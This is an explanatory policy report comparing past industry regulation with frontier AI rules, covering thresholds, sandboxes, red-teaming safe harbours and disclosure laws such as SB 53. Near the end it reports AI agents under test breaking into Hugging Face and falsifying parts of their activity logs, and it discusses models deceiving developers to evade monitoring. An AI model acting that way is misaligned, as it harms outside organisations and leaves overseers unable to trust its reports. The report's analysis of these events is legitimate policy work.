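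Closing nuclear plants can also cause deaths. The economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha estimated that Germany's decision to close reactors early after the 2011 Fukushima accident led to about 1,100 extra deaths a year, mostly from air pollution, because coal plants replaced much of the lost power. In 2024 the US Congress ordered the NRC to state in its mission that regulation should not unnecessarily limit the benefits of nuclear energy. A 2025 presidential order set an 18-month limit for decisions on new reactors. It is too early to know whether either change will make reactors cheaper, or how the deadline will affect the quality of the reviews.

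### Aircraft

People in AI policy most often want to copy commercial aviation's safety record. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra of MIT estimated that the worldwide risk of death per passenger boarding fell from one in 350,000 in 1968–77 to one in 13.7 million in 2018–22. The later period includes both 737 MAX crashes.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves each aircraft design, factory and pilot. The separate National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents but cannot make rules, so it can criticize the FAA's rules without criticizing its own work. Since 1976 NASA has run a confidential system through which pilots and controllers report near misses, with some protection from punishment. Nobody can say exactly how much of the improvement in safety came from regulation, because jet engines, simulators and weather forecasts also got better, but the FAA was clearly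 responsible for some measures. For example, after an airliner hit a ridge in Virginia in 1974, the FAA required airlines to install a device that warns pilots when they are too close to the ground.

The FAA says that certifying a new type of aircraft can take five to nine years, while approving a change to an existing type takes less time. Manufacturers therefore have a reason to keep modifying old designs. Boeing based the 737 MAX on a design that the FAA first certified in 1967, and had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per plane if pilots needed simulator training for the new version.

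Boeing's 737 MAX had new software that could push the nose down automatically, using data from only one sensor at a time. The FAA has long let selected employees of manufacturers do part of its checking because it cannot hire enough engineers. For the MAX, it handed most of the certification work to Boeing. The company made the software more powerful late in development, and key FAA officials did not understand the change. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of responding employees who did this work for the FAA reported undue pressure.

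A Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018. Weeks later the FAA estimated that without a fix there could be about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet, and it let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on the fix. A second MAX crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019, bringing the number of people killed to 346. China grounded the plane the day after the second crash. The FAA grounded it two days after China did, and kept it grounded for 20 months.

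Congress responded with a 2020 law that tightened supervision of company employees who act for the FAA. After a panel blew off a new MAX in flight in January 2024, the FAA capped production at 38 aircraft a month until Boeing's quality improved. It did not raise the limit until October 2025. The cap was milder than grounding and more forceful than a fine, and it was close to the adaptive speed limit that Koh and Sanguanmoo recommend.

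Frontier developers already do most of the testing of their own models, so the Boeing 737 MAX is the closest historical warning. Delegating certification work to manufacturers saved the FAA money and time for decades. It became dangerous when the agency could no longer tell which parts of the work it needed to check itself.

### Banks

The best evidence that inspectors matter separately from rules comes from banking. In the 1980s, twelve regional offices supervised most of America's savings and loan associations, or thrifts, which mainly made home loans. In 1983 the office for five southern states moved from Little Rock, Arkansas, to Dallas, partly because Dallas had a better airport, and most of its supervisors quit rather than go. Bank Director's *When All the Examiners Left* reports that this left two field agents to supervise almost 500 thrifts.

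*The Effect of Bank Supervision on Risk Taking* (Kandrac and Schlusche, 2017) compared unsupervised thrifts with supervised ones under the same regulations. The unsupervised thrifts increased the share of their assets in risky property investments by up to five percentage points. More of them failed, and each failure cost the public insurance fund more. The extra risk-taking stopped two years later, after the government brought in examiners from other parts of the country. Commercial banks in the same region had a different supervisor and did not show this pattern, so the local economy was probably not the cause.

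Strict supervision need not reduce useful lending. Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, in *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance*, found that banks which received more attention from supervisors were less risky, no less profitable and grew just as fast. Granja and Leuz (2022), in *The Death of a Regulator*, studied thrifts that had to change supervisor in 2011, when Congress abolished the lenient Office of Thrift Supervision. The new supervisors made them admit more losses and improve their management. Lending to small businesses then rose by about 10% without more bad loans, though thrifts with little capital cut their lending. Correia, Luck and Verner (2025), in *Supervising Failing Banks*, found a similar trade-off in the 2008 crisis, when stricter supervisors closed failing banks sooner and more cheaply but credit could shrink.

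Before 2008, however, a bank that disliked its supervisor could often switch to another. Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2012) found in *Inconsistent Regulators* that when state and federal examiners took turns inspecting the same banks, the federal examiners downgraded them about twice as often. Rezende (2014) showed in *The Effects of Bank Charter Switching on Supervisory Ratings* that banks received better ratings after switching supervisors, and that those banks failed more often than others with the same rating.

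Countrywide, one of the biggest mortgage lenders, decided in 2006 to move $88.9 billion of assets to the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS), a regulator some people considered more tolerant, according to American Banker's *Countrywide to Drop Bank Charter in Favor of OTS* (2006). The OTS announced its approval four months later in *OTS Approves Countrywide Application* (2007). The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which investigated the crisis for Congress, called the whole system "a race to the weakest supervisor".

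The OTS also supervised Washington Mutual, whose collapse in 2008 is the largest bank failure in US history. Its examiners found more than 500 serious deficiencies between 2004 and 2008, according to The Regulatory Review's *Report on Financial Crisis Singles Out the Office of Thrift Supervision*, but the agency took no formal enforcement action. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Senate Subcommittee Holds Second Hearing on Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* describes how managers overruled staff. When one official called a type of loan unsafe, a superior dismissed him as a "lone ranger". The bank's fees made up 12–15% of the agency's budget. The OTS also kept out examiners from the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which would have to pay depositors if the bank failed.

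Congress later made this kind of regulator shopping harder. A bank now generally cannot switch charters while it has an unresolved supervisory action against it, according to the consultancy FedFin (2024). Other banks can still switch, and Alix (2026), in *Does Your Bank's Charter Align With Its Strategy?*, reported in March that more banks were considering it. The lawyer she quotes says their reason is growth plans, not finding a softer regulator.

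In *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, Mehta (2026) draws two lessons for AI from the financial crisis. The first is that examiners can find a risk without anyone acting on it, as happened at Washington Mutual. The second is that a supervisor who checks one firm at a time can miss a danger that builds up across all of them. For example, a trick that defeats one AI company's safeguards may work on similar models elsewhere before anyone has warned the other companies. Mehta proposes a shared reporting centre, along with safeguards that tighten as models become more capable, like the capital that banks must hold against losses. Bank capital is measured in dollars, but AI safety has no equivalent unit yet. His measures, such as hours of expert testing weighted by the tester's independence, are a first attempt, and he describes the weights as placeholders.

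### Software

Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, gave people rights over their personal data and let authorities fine a company up to 4% of its yearly revenue or €20 million, whichever is larger. It applies to any company in the world that handles the data of people in the EU. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared when the law took effect, and launches of new apps fell by 47%.

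The apps that left because of GDPR probably matter less than the ones that never launched. Owners know what their existing apps earn, so the apps they withdrew were presumably not worth the trouble of complying. Nobody can tell beforehand which new apps will succeed, so the law also prevented some future hits. The number of new apps that became popular fell by more than 40%, according to NBER's *Impacts of the European Union's Data Protection Regulations*. Janßen and colleagues estimate that in the long run the value users get from apps would be 32% lower. In their survey of 650 German developers, one in seven had removed an app because of the law, and one in eleven had finished an app and decided not to launch it.

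The benefits are harder to see. Apps became less intrusive, but they had been moving that way before the law. Janßen and colleagues also cite two studies that found tracking by outside companies fell only temporarily. They do not estimate the value of privacy, so the 32% loss does not account for any privacy gains. A column in The Irish Times objected that some of the lost innovation was the kind Cambridge Analytica had exploited when it misused people's data for political campaigns. Because the law reaches developers everywhere, the researchers also had no unaffected group of apps for comparison, and had to rely partly on timing to attribute a sudden worldwide change to the law.

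Software changes about as fast as AI does, but the GDPR covered hobbyists and large companies alike. A law that applies only to a handful of frontier developers would not drive a third of them out of business. The study is a better guide to what could happen if lawmakers imposed duties on everyone who builds a product on top of a model.

### Which designs went with good results

None of these industries matches frontier AI on every point that matters for a regulator.

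| Industry | How fast products change | Number of firms | Testing before use | Undoing a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs | Years | Hundreds | Trials on patients with measured results | Withdraw the drug |
| Nuclear power | Decades | Dozens | Well-understood physics, but rare accidents need modelling | Shut the plant; contamination remains |
| Large aircraft | Years | Two dominate | Flight tests and simulators | Ground the fleet |
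| Banks | Months to years | Thousands | Loan files and accounts | Close or sell the bank; a wider crisis may remain |
| Apps | Weeks | A great many | Inspection of what data the app collects | Remove the app; leaked data stays out |
| Frontier models | Months | A handful | Tests that a model may recognise as tests | Withdraw a closed model; nobody can recall open weights |

Aircraft regulation is the closest precedent for overseeing a few powerful AI manufacturers that know more than their regulator, and banking regulation is the closest for overseeing an activity that changes between inspections. No earlier regulator has dealt with a product that anyone can copy for free after it has turned out to be dangerous.

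The strongest evidence is for regular inspection by people who do not work for the firm, because the Dallas move comes close to a controlled experiment. The MAX also supports this, though it is only one case. Written rules did little on their own. The thrifts near Dallas had the same rulebook as other thrifts, and Three Mile Island had a very long one.

Few of the failures happened because regulators lacked power. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that regulators had ample power in many areas and chose not to use it, and the FAA could have grounded the MAX after the first crash. In both cases, the bigger problem was who would lose money or face an angry company if the regulator acted. New AI laws tend to focus instead on what a regulator may do.

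Fees from companies made the FDA faster, apparently to patients' benefit, but they helped make the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) timid. One difference is that a drug company that wants to sell in America must apply to the FDA, whereas a bank could leave the OTS for another regulator and take its fees along. Another is that a single bank supplied more than a tenth of the OTS's income. An AI regulator funded by fees from five or six frontier developers would also depend heavily on a few companies, even if it were the only regulator in the country.

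Timing matters almost as much as strictness. The FDA lost its time limit for reviews in 1962, and drug launches fell. In 1992 it got deadlines and the staff to meet them, and reviews sped up with what seems to have been a modest loss of safety. Politicians who want only the deadlines can easily overlook the staff. Nuclear builders suffered most from requirements that changed after construction had begun. For frontier models, avoiding this would mean setting the required tests before the main training run and changing them afterwards only if someone finds a serious new danger.

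Aviation's practice of learning from small failures imposes little burden by comparison and has few critics. It relies on investigators who don't write the rules and on a way to report mistakes without losing one's job, neither of which blocks any product. It also depends on having enough failures that are small enough to learn from, and aviation has had plenty. Lighter treatment for modified products deserves more suspicion. It saves work when the change is minor, but it gives companies a reason to describe big changes as small ones. This is a concern for AI because developers often release new versions of existing models.

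The largest measured losses of new products came from rules that applied to every product regardless of how much harm it could do. The 1962 law required the same proof of effectiveness for a minor remedy as for a powerful drug, and most of the GDPR's requirements applied to one-person app developers as well as Facebook.

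## Which companies and AI systems should the rules cover?

Lawmakers can keep AI rules from spreading as widely as the GDPR did by carefully choosing the regulatory perimeter, which separates the companies and systems a rule covers from those it doesn't. Choosing it well can protect more useful work than any concession to the firms covered. In the earlier invented example, the pre-release check costs the public about $350 million per model. Extending the check to 20 equally valuable models that could not cause a disaster would cost another $7 billion without preventing any disasters.

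### Use, computation, size or capability

The EU's AI Act regulates many systems by what people use them for. It lists eight high-risk areas, including hiring, education, policing and critical infrastructure, and also treats AI safety components in products such as medical devices as high-risk. Even a simple program that ranks job applicants must meet strict requirements, while one that recommends films faces almost none. Britain relied more fully on regulating use. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) describes its 2022 policy of leaving AI to existing regulators and regulating its use "rather than the technology itself". After ChatGPT appeared, concern grew that this would not be enough. The government elected in 2024 promised to fill the gap, but had not done so when the paper was written.

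Rules on how AI is used suit harms that depend on the setting, such as an unfair refusal of a loan. They don't suit a model that deceives its users, because the users can't see or fix the fault. Such rules can also affect a very wide range of businesses. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, examine a Texas bill on AI that influences important decisions, such as hiring. Under the bill, a small business might have had to write an impact assessment before advertising a job on social media, because the site's algorithm decides who sees the advertisement.

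A second approach counts the arithmetic operations used to train a model. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 operations (a 1 followed by 25 zeros). California, New York and Illinois set the threshold ten times higher, at 10^26. Developers can estimate the number of operations, and so whether the law will apply, before they pay for training.

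But the amount of computation used to train a model is only a rough guide to how dangerous it is. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that did better than many larger ones at mathematics and coding because it did more computation before answering each question. Ball and Ramakrishnan think S.B. 1047, the vetoed California bill, would almost certainly not have covered it. Training computation is also hard to count, because lawmakers have to decide whether to include the computation used to produce artificial training data or in failed training runs, and how to treat a model that keeps learning after release.

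Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate the developer rather than the model. Their sample text covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on research and development of general-purpose AI in the past calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They compare frontier AI with banking, where a failure in a firm's procedures can make a safe product dangerous overnight, whereas a drug rarely becomes riskier after it leaves the factory. Rules for the whole company can cover risks that have little to do with any one model, such as a stolen training method or a saboteur on the staff. They also remove the need to decide when an altered model becomes a new one.

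A company might split its spending among subsidiaries to stay under a spending threshold. Courts and regulators already treat such subsidiaries as one company in banking and labour law, and the split would be hard to hide in an industry with so few frontier developers. US lawmakers have mostly preferred to measure size by revenue. California treats a frontier developer as "large" when it and its affiliates have revenue above $500 million a year, according to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*. Hendrix (2026), in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, notes that the same revenue threshold in a federal draft would cover OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI.

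The June 2026 executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), uses tested capability to determine which models it covers. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) sets a threshold using classified tests of how well models can carry out cyber operations. Developers who volunteer give the government access to models above that threshold for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The government finished this voluntary framework by its August deadline but would not publish it, as Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done*.

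That secrecy removes one of the main benefits of a clear line. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) points out that export controls have long had published thresholds, such as the length of encryption keys, while officials kept their assessment methods secret. Companies could therefore work out their own obligations.

A model's capabilities indicate its danger more directly than the money or computation used to train it, but developers usually learn what those capabilities are only during or after training. If a bad test result brings a model under the law, developers also have a reason to avoid looking for problems. Lawmakers could avoid this by requiring every developer that spends more than a set amount to run the tests, then using the results to decide which models need stricter checks.

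The lines in force and under discussion differ a good deal:

| Law or proposal | Position in December 2026 | Who or what it covers |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Law | Systemic risk presumed above 10^25 operations |
| California, New York and Illinois | Enacted | Models above 10^26 operations; further duties for large developers (over $500 million in yearly revenue in California) |
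| Executive Order 14409 | Voluntary scheme | Models above a secret line in cyber tests |
| Great American AI Act | Discussion draft, June | Above 10^26 operations and $50 million in yearly revenue; further duties above $500 million |
| FRONTIER Act | July text, since revised | Above 10^26 operations; "large" means over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending across three years |
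| AI Kill Switch Act | Bill | Systems that cost over $100 million in computing to train and earned at least $500 million in the past year |
| Ball and Ramakrishnan | Proposal | Developers spending over $1 billion a year on AI research and development |

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) also has a top tier, for developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. Independent verification organisations would assess the companies in this tier. The bill's sponsor, Lori Trahan, has since revised it. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, count it among three serious bills in Congress.

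### Five hard cases

Each line leaves out something that worries its critics, as five awkward cases show.

| Case | By use | By computation | By developer's size | By tested capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up adapting an existing model | Covered in listed areas | Usually outside | Outside | Covered if the changes make it dangerous |
| Rich laboratory with no revenue | Outside until someone uses its product | Covered | Covered by spending, outside by revenue | Covered if someone tests it |
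| Model used only by its developer | Mostly outside | Depends on the law | Covered if the developer is large | Covered only if tests come before internal use |
| Open-weight model | Covers those who use it in listed areas | Covers the original developer | Covers only large developers | Covers the original, not altered copies |
| Cheap model matching last year's frontier | Covered in listed areas | Often outside | Often outside | Covered if the line stays where it was |

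Rules based on training computation are fairly sensible for start-ups that adapt someone else's model. California counts the computation used for later adjustments as well as for the original training, but a firm is a frontier developer only if it has itself used, or intends to use, enough to reach the threshold. A two-person firm therefore isn't covered just because it adjusts a huge model. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines generally treat a firm that modifies a model as its provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training computation. Rules based on use are harsher, since a start-up selling a tool for screening job applicants faces the high-risk duties whatever its size.

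Requiring a minimum revenue is a plain drafting mistake, because a laboratory can raise enough money to train large models before it sells anything. Safe Superintelligence, founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, had raised about $3 billion by 2025 without selling a product. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the Great American AI Act draft, unlike the state laws, requires even an ordinary "frontier developer" to have revenue above $50 million. A laboratory with no revenue could train the largest model in the world and have no duties under those rules. In California, it would have the basic duties but not those for large developers.

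A spending test works better, but the period it covers matters. A laboratory that spent $3 billion evenly over four years would spend $750 million a year, below Ball and Ramakrishnan's $1 billion annual threshold. It would meet the FRONTIER Act's spending test, which uses a three-year total, but not the bill's revenue test.

Models that never leave the company are a more serious gap. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Homeland Security Department order a shutdown only of systems that operators offer to others. Its sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed that an agent under test had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the breach involved an unreleased model and began inside a structured test, both of which the bill leaves out. The June executive order has a similar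 gap, because it gives the government access during a period leading up to a planned release. EU duties for general-purpose models mostly begin when a company puts a model on the market. California's law, however, applies from the start of training, and the FRONTIER Act would require large developers to decide, under a published framework, whether a model is safe enough for their own use.

Nobody can recall an open-weight model, so a rule works best when it applies at the model's first release. Retraining a copy to remove the safeguards takes far less computation than any threshold in the table. The FRONTIER Act lists releasing a model's weights as an example of a "substantial modification" that calls for a new assessment of catastrophic risk. The Kill Switch Act would rarely apply to open-weight models, because a model that its maker gives away is unlikely to earn $500 million.

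The EU treats openness partly as a benefit, so it excuses developers of free, openly licensed models from much of the paperwork unless the model poses systemic risk. Universities and small firms gain most from this, since they can study and change such models without permission. The exception for systemic risk makes sense because the same openness lets everyone download a dangerous capability and gives no protection against it.

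Cheap models are the hardest case for any rule based on money or computation. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which roughly matched OpenAI's best reasoning model from a few months earlier. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated that training R1's base model took about a third of the computation set as the EU's threshold and a thirtieth of California's. A rule based on tested capability should cover such a model, but only if its developer submits it for testing. Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* cites a Politico report that federal vetting would apply only to American developers' top products and exempt cheaper software.

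### Thresholds that go out of date

A threshold set at a fixed number of training operations becomes outdated in two ways. Developers learn to build equally capable models with fewer operations, so dangerous models fall below the threshold. They also use more operations every year, so the threshold comes to cover ordinary models that are no longer near the frontier.

Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computation needed to train a model to a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a model that needs 10^26 operations today would need about 3.5 × 10^25 in a year and 1.25 × 10^25 in two. An equally capable model would fall below California's threshold almost at once and the EU's within about 27 months. The estimate is uncertain and comes from a period before most companies adopted models like o1, but the pace would have to be much slower for a fixed threshold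 to last.

A fixed threshold could also cover too many models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will have been trained with more than 10^25 operations by the end of 2028, and between 45 and 148 with more than 10^26. A regulator with a small technical staff could not look closely at that many. The paper also tests a moving threshold, which covers models within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far and captures a steady 14 to 16 models a year in the central forecast. This keeps the number manageable but would miss more dangerous models, because it drops a model once others have grown larger, even if it can still do the same harm.

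Lawmakers have mostly dealt with thresholds going out of date by asking someone to review them. The draft Great American AI Act would have officials recommend changes to its definitions every year from 2028. The European Commission can raise or lower the EU's threshold itself. The FRONTIER Act's July text lets an official raise the computing, revenue and spending thresholds but never lower them. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) describes the aim as reaching the developers whose activities present catastrophic risk. Meeting that aim might require lowering the computing threshold, because training is quickly becoming more efficient.

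Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Act defines a frontier model by its capabilities rather than by a fixed number, and it includes systems that combine several models, according to King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access*. Including these systems matters because many small models working together might be as dangerous as one large model. But companies would be less certain whether the rules cover them, so they would need to know the tests well in advance.

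A rule based on how much a developer spends will probably stay useful longer than any of these, since the companies at the frontier change less often than their models. It does not help once many small firms have models with dangerous abilities. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good answer to this. They suspect that tight controls on everyone who holds a powerful model would threaten personal liberty and might not work without international agreement. They favour spending heavily on protecting critical infrastructure.

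An exemption for small firms can leave out some dangerous ones, and the remedy depends on the danger. Some tools for designing proteins or viruses need far less computation than a chatbot. President Biden's 2023 executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required developers to report most models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but set the threshold at 10^23 for those trained mainly on biological sequence data. A lower threshold for one dangerous subject covers small developers in that field without burdening the rest. Ritchie and colleagues similarly want Britain to adopt defences against the misuse of biological design tools, separately from its regulator for the most advanced AI.

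Representative Pramila Jayapal's framework is at the other extreme and would exempt no AI company. Companies worth $1 billion or more would need a charter from Congress, and smaller ones would need one from a new federal authority. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) notes that the framework does not define "AI company". Depending on the definition, a start-up with a chatbot for dentists might need a federal charter.

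### Room to experiment

Exempting research is difficult. The EU's AI Act exempts systems and models built solely for scientific research, and most testing before a product goes on the market, but not tests in real-world conditions. This is plainly right for a university, but a frontier developer that runs thousands of AI agents on its own research is also doing research, and recursive self-improvement would begin that way. The bill that New York's legislature passed in 2025 based its exemption on the institution instead, covering accredited colleges that do academic research. Companies would find this exemption harder to use, but it would also cover a college that spent billions on training models.

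A regulatory sandbox is a supervised trial under relaxed rules. A firm applies with a particular product, and the regulator agrees which rules to relax, for how long, for how many customers and with what safeguards. The regulator watches the results, and at the end the firm seeks full permission, changes the product or stops. In January 2026, Utah let Doctronic, a health start-up, use AI to renew routine prescriptions, with doctors reviewing the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine. Texas allows trials of up to 36 months. The EU's AI Act requires member states to set up sandboxes, generally free for small firms. The Act exempts participants who follow the agreed plan in good faith from administrative fines, but they remain liable for any damage they cause.

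The best evidence that sandboxes help comes from finance. Britain's financial regulator opened the first one in 2016. *Inside the Regulatory Sandbox* (2020), by Giulio Cornelli and colleagues at the Bank for International Settlements, found that firms that entered it raised 15% more capital afterwards than firms that did not, and that their chance of raising any rose by 50%. Part of the gain seems to have come from investors learning more about the firms. But the regulator picked the participants, so some might have done well anyway, and money raised doesn't measure safety or whether customers got better products. The regulator also reported that about 90% of the firms that finished testing in the first group went on towards a wider launch, but this is little evidence of how they would have fared without the sandbox.

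Nobody has comparable results for AI yet. The method suits products whose harms grow with the number of users, such as a medical chatbot, because a trial with 500 patients limits the damage. It offers much less protection against a model that could help build a weapon, since one malicious user is enough to cause the harm.

Companies' terms of service also hinder independent safety researchers. To find out whether a chatbot will help with a cyberattack, a researcher has to ask it to, and the company may close the researcher's account or threaten to sue. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) proposed that companies promise not to sue or suspend people who test models in good faith and report flaws responsibly. It suggested letting universities or other outside bodies decide who qualifies, so that companies could not exclude their critics. Since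 2022, the US Justice Department has had a policy of not prosecuting good-faith security research under the main computer crime law, but companies can still sue. In 2024 the Copyright Office declined to recommend an exemption from copyright law for this kind of AI research, mainly because it thought the obstacles came from companies' control of their platforms.

Under the FRONTIER Act's July text, giving an outsider access to a model mainly to evaluate it would not count as deploying it, so a developer could invite testers without triggering the duties that come with a release.

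## What do disclosure and incident-reporting laws achieve?

American laws on frontier models mostly require the developers they cover to disclose information, rather than to get permission. California passed the first, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act (usually called SB 53), in September 2025. Within months of the law taking effect in January 2026, AI agents were breaking into other organisations' computers, so its first year shows fairly well what a disclosure law can and cannot do.

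### SB 53 step by step

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a frontier model will help to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition only covers harm that results from the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

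A large frontier developer must publish a safety framework covering ten topics, including how it decides that a model is dangerous, uses outside assessors, protects unreleased models from theft and manages the risks of using its own models internally. The Act lets the company decide what to write on each topic, but the company must then comply with it. This turns a voluntary promise into a legal duty, though a fairly flexible one, because the company can change its framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

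The other duties differ in who owes them and who gets to read the result:

| What the developer must provide | Who owes it | Who receives it | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Large developers | The public | Review every year |
| Report on a new model | All frontier developers, with risk assessments from large ones | The public | At or before release |
| Summary of risks from internal use | Large developers | California's Office of Emergency Services, in confidence | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the company sets |
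| Report of a critical safety incident | All frontier developers | Office of Emergency Services, in confidence | 15 days after discovery |
| Warning of imminent death or serious injury | All frontier developers | Police or another suitable authority | 24 hours after discovery |

The definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. It covers harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized, as well as model theft, tampering or loss of control that causes death or injury. It also covers a model deceiving its developer to evade monitoring. This is the only kind that requires no actual harm, but the deception must materially increase catastrophic risk and happen outside a test designed to provoke it.

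SB 53 also protects whistleblowers, but only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of such incidents. A developer may not punish these employees for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible colleague about a breach of the Act or a substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, and it may not use contracts to prevent such reports. Large developers must run an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. If an employee shows in court that speaking up contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. These protections are generous but cover few people. An engineer who trains models would probably have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which concerns reports of law-breaking, though much of what worries people inside these companies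 is legal.

Only the attorney general can sue for a penalty, which is at most $1 million per violation. That maximum is 0.2% of yearly revenue for a company just above the $500 million threshold for "large" developers, and 0.005% for a company with $20 billion in revenue. The penalty clause applies only to large developers, so a smaller frontier developer must report incidents but faces no fine under that clause if it doesn't.

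### New York and the European Union

New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act in March 2026. An earlier version, described by Phillips-Robins and Singer in *The State of State AI Law* (2025), would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an "unreasonable" risk of more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The governor's amendments removed that ban and brought the Act much closer to SB 53.

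The remaining differences are mostly administrative. Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act* explains that large developers must register with the state's Department of Financial Services before they develop or operate a frontier model in New York, and must pay a share of the department's costs. They have 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, adds that the department's new AI office can write its own rules. That power may matter more than the shorter deadline. California's emergency office has no general power to say what a safety framework should contain, so any improvement there must come from the legislature.

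The EU's rules go further, because its four duties for the most powerful models apply regardless of what developers put in their own plans. Every developer of a general-purpose model must also keep technical records, give information to firms that build on the model, and publish a summary of its training data. The voluntary Code of Practice gives a company two days to file a first incident report for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. Fines under the EU's rules can reach 3% of worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. The company with $20 billion in revenue could pay $600 million in Europe for a failure that would cost it $1 million in California.

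The public sees less under the European system. Companies that sign the code send their full frameworks and model reports to the AI Office, but they have to publish only a summary, and only where doing so helps reduce the risk. The code also lets each company set the level of risk it will accept, as long as it justifies the choice. On that point, the European approach is closer to California's than its reputation suggests.

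### The reasoning behind "trust but verify"

SB 53 grew out of Governor Gavin Newsom's 2024 veto of a stricter bill, SB 1047. Newsom asked a group of academics for advice, and they produced *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which set out an approach called "trust but verify".

Disclosure and incident-reporting laws respond to the evidence dilemma. Companies know far more than officials about how their models behave, so the state lets them design their own precautions but requires them to disclose what they do and what they find. Public bodies check these disclosures, and legislators use them to write later rules.

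This depends on checking, and SB 53 provides little of it. A company must say how far outside evaluators took part in its risk assessments, but the law doesn't require it to use any. Otherwise the state relies on whistleblowers, the attorney general and a ban on misleading statements. In September 2026, Newsom signed two laws that set standards for AI auditors and create a register of them, as CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* reported. These laws are a step towards the outside audits that Illinois will require.

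### The first year

In November 2026 Singer and colleagues published an assessment of SB 53 for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. They call the law a critical first step that should not be the last. They argue that California needs better ways to evaluate models, more information about serious incidents and a way to address recursive self-improvement. They expect early administrative choices, such as how much detail a framework needs and which incident reports officials look at first, to shape the system for years. Even a government that wanted to approve models before release would need most of the same information.

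One co-writer has since moved to Anthropic, another to the state office that receives the incident reports, and an adviser to OpenAI. Those jobs are part of what makes their expertise valuable, but they also mean there are few independent judgments of the law.

Nobody outside government can yet say how many incidents companies have reported, because the reports are confidential and the first yearly summary, with anonymous totals, is not due until 2027. In August, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, told a hearing that it was "unclear" whether anyone was complying with SB 53.

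The published frameworks have been more useful, because anyone can compare them with what a company does. In May OpenAI published a framework in which it promised to rate each new model from one to three for the risk of cyberattack, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies, found no such ratings in the documents for three later releases. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI had instead assessed the models under an older internal framework. According to the Midas Project, the older framework does not cover loss of control. OpenAI says it is confident that it complied with the law.

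Whoever is right, a small non-profit could make this accusation from public documents alone, and the attorney general can act on it. Before 2026, OpenAI could have ignored its own framework without breaking any law on AI safety. But punishing broken promises also gives companies a reason to make vague ones, which is a weakness in the law's design. OpenAI is open to the charge because its promise was specific. A company that had promised only to "consider loss of control where appropriate" would have been almost impossible to catch.

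### Two incidents and when the authorities heard of them

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during tests that ran between May and July 2026. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, engineers saw some unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. OpenAI disclosed the incident that month.

SB 53 played no part in that. According to Mission Local, a deputy director of the Office of Emergency Services told the August hearing that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report. Nobody had died or been injured, so only the clause on deceptive models could have applied. There was an argument for using it because outside investigators found that the agents had falsified parts of their activity logs, but the state would also have had to show that the deception materially increased the risk of a catastrophe.

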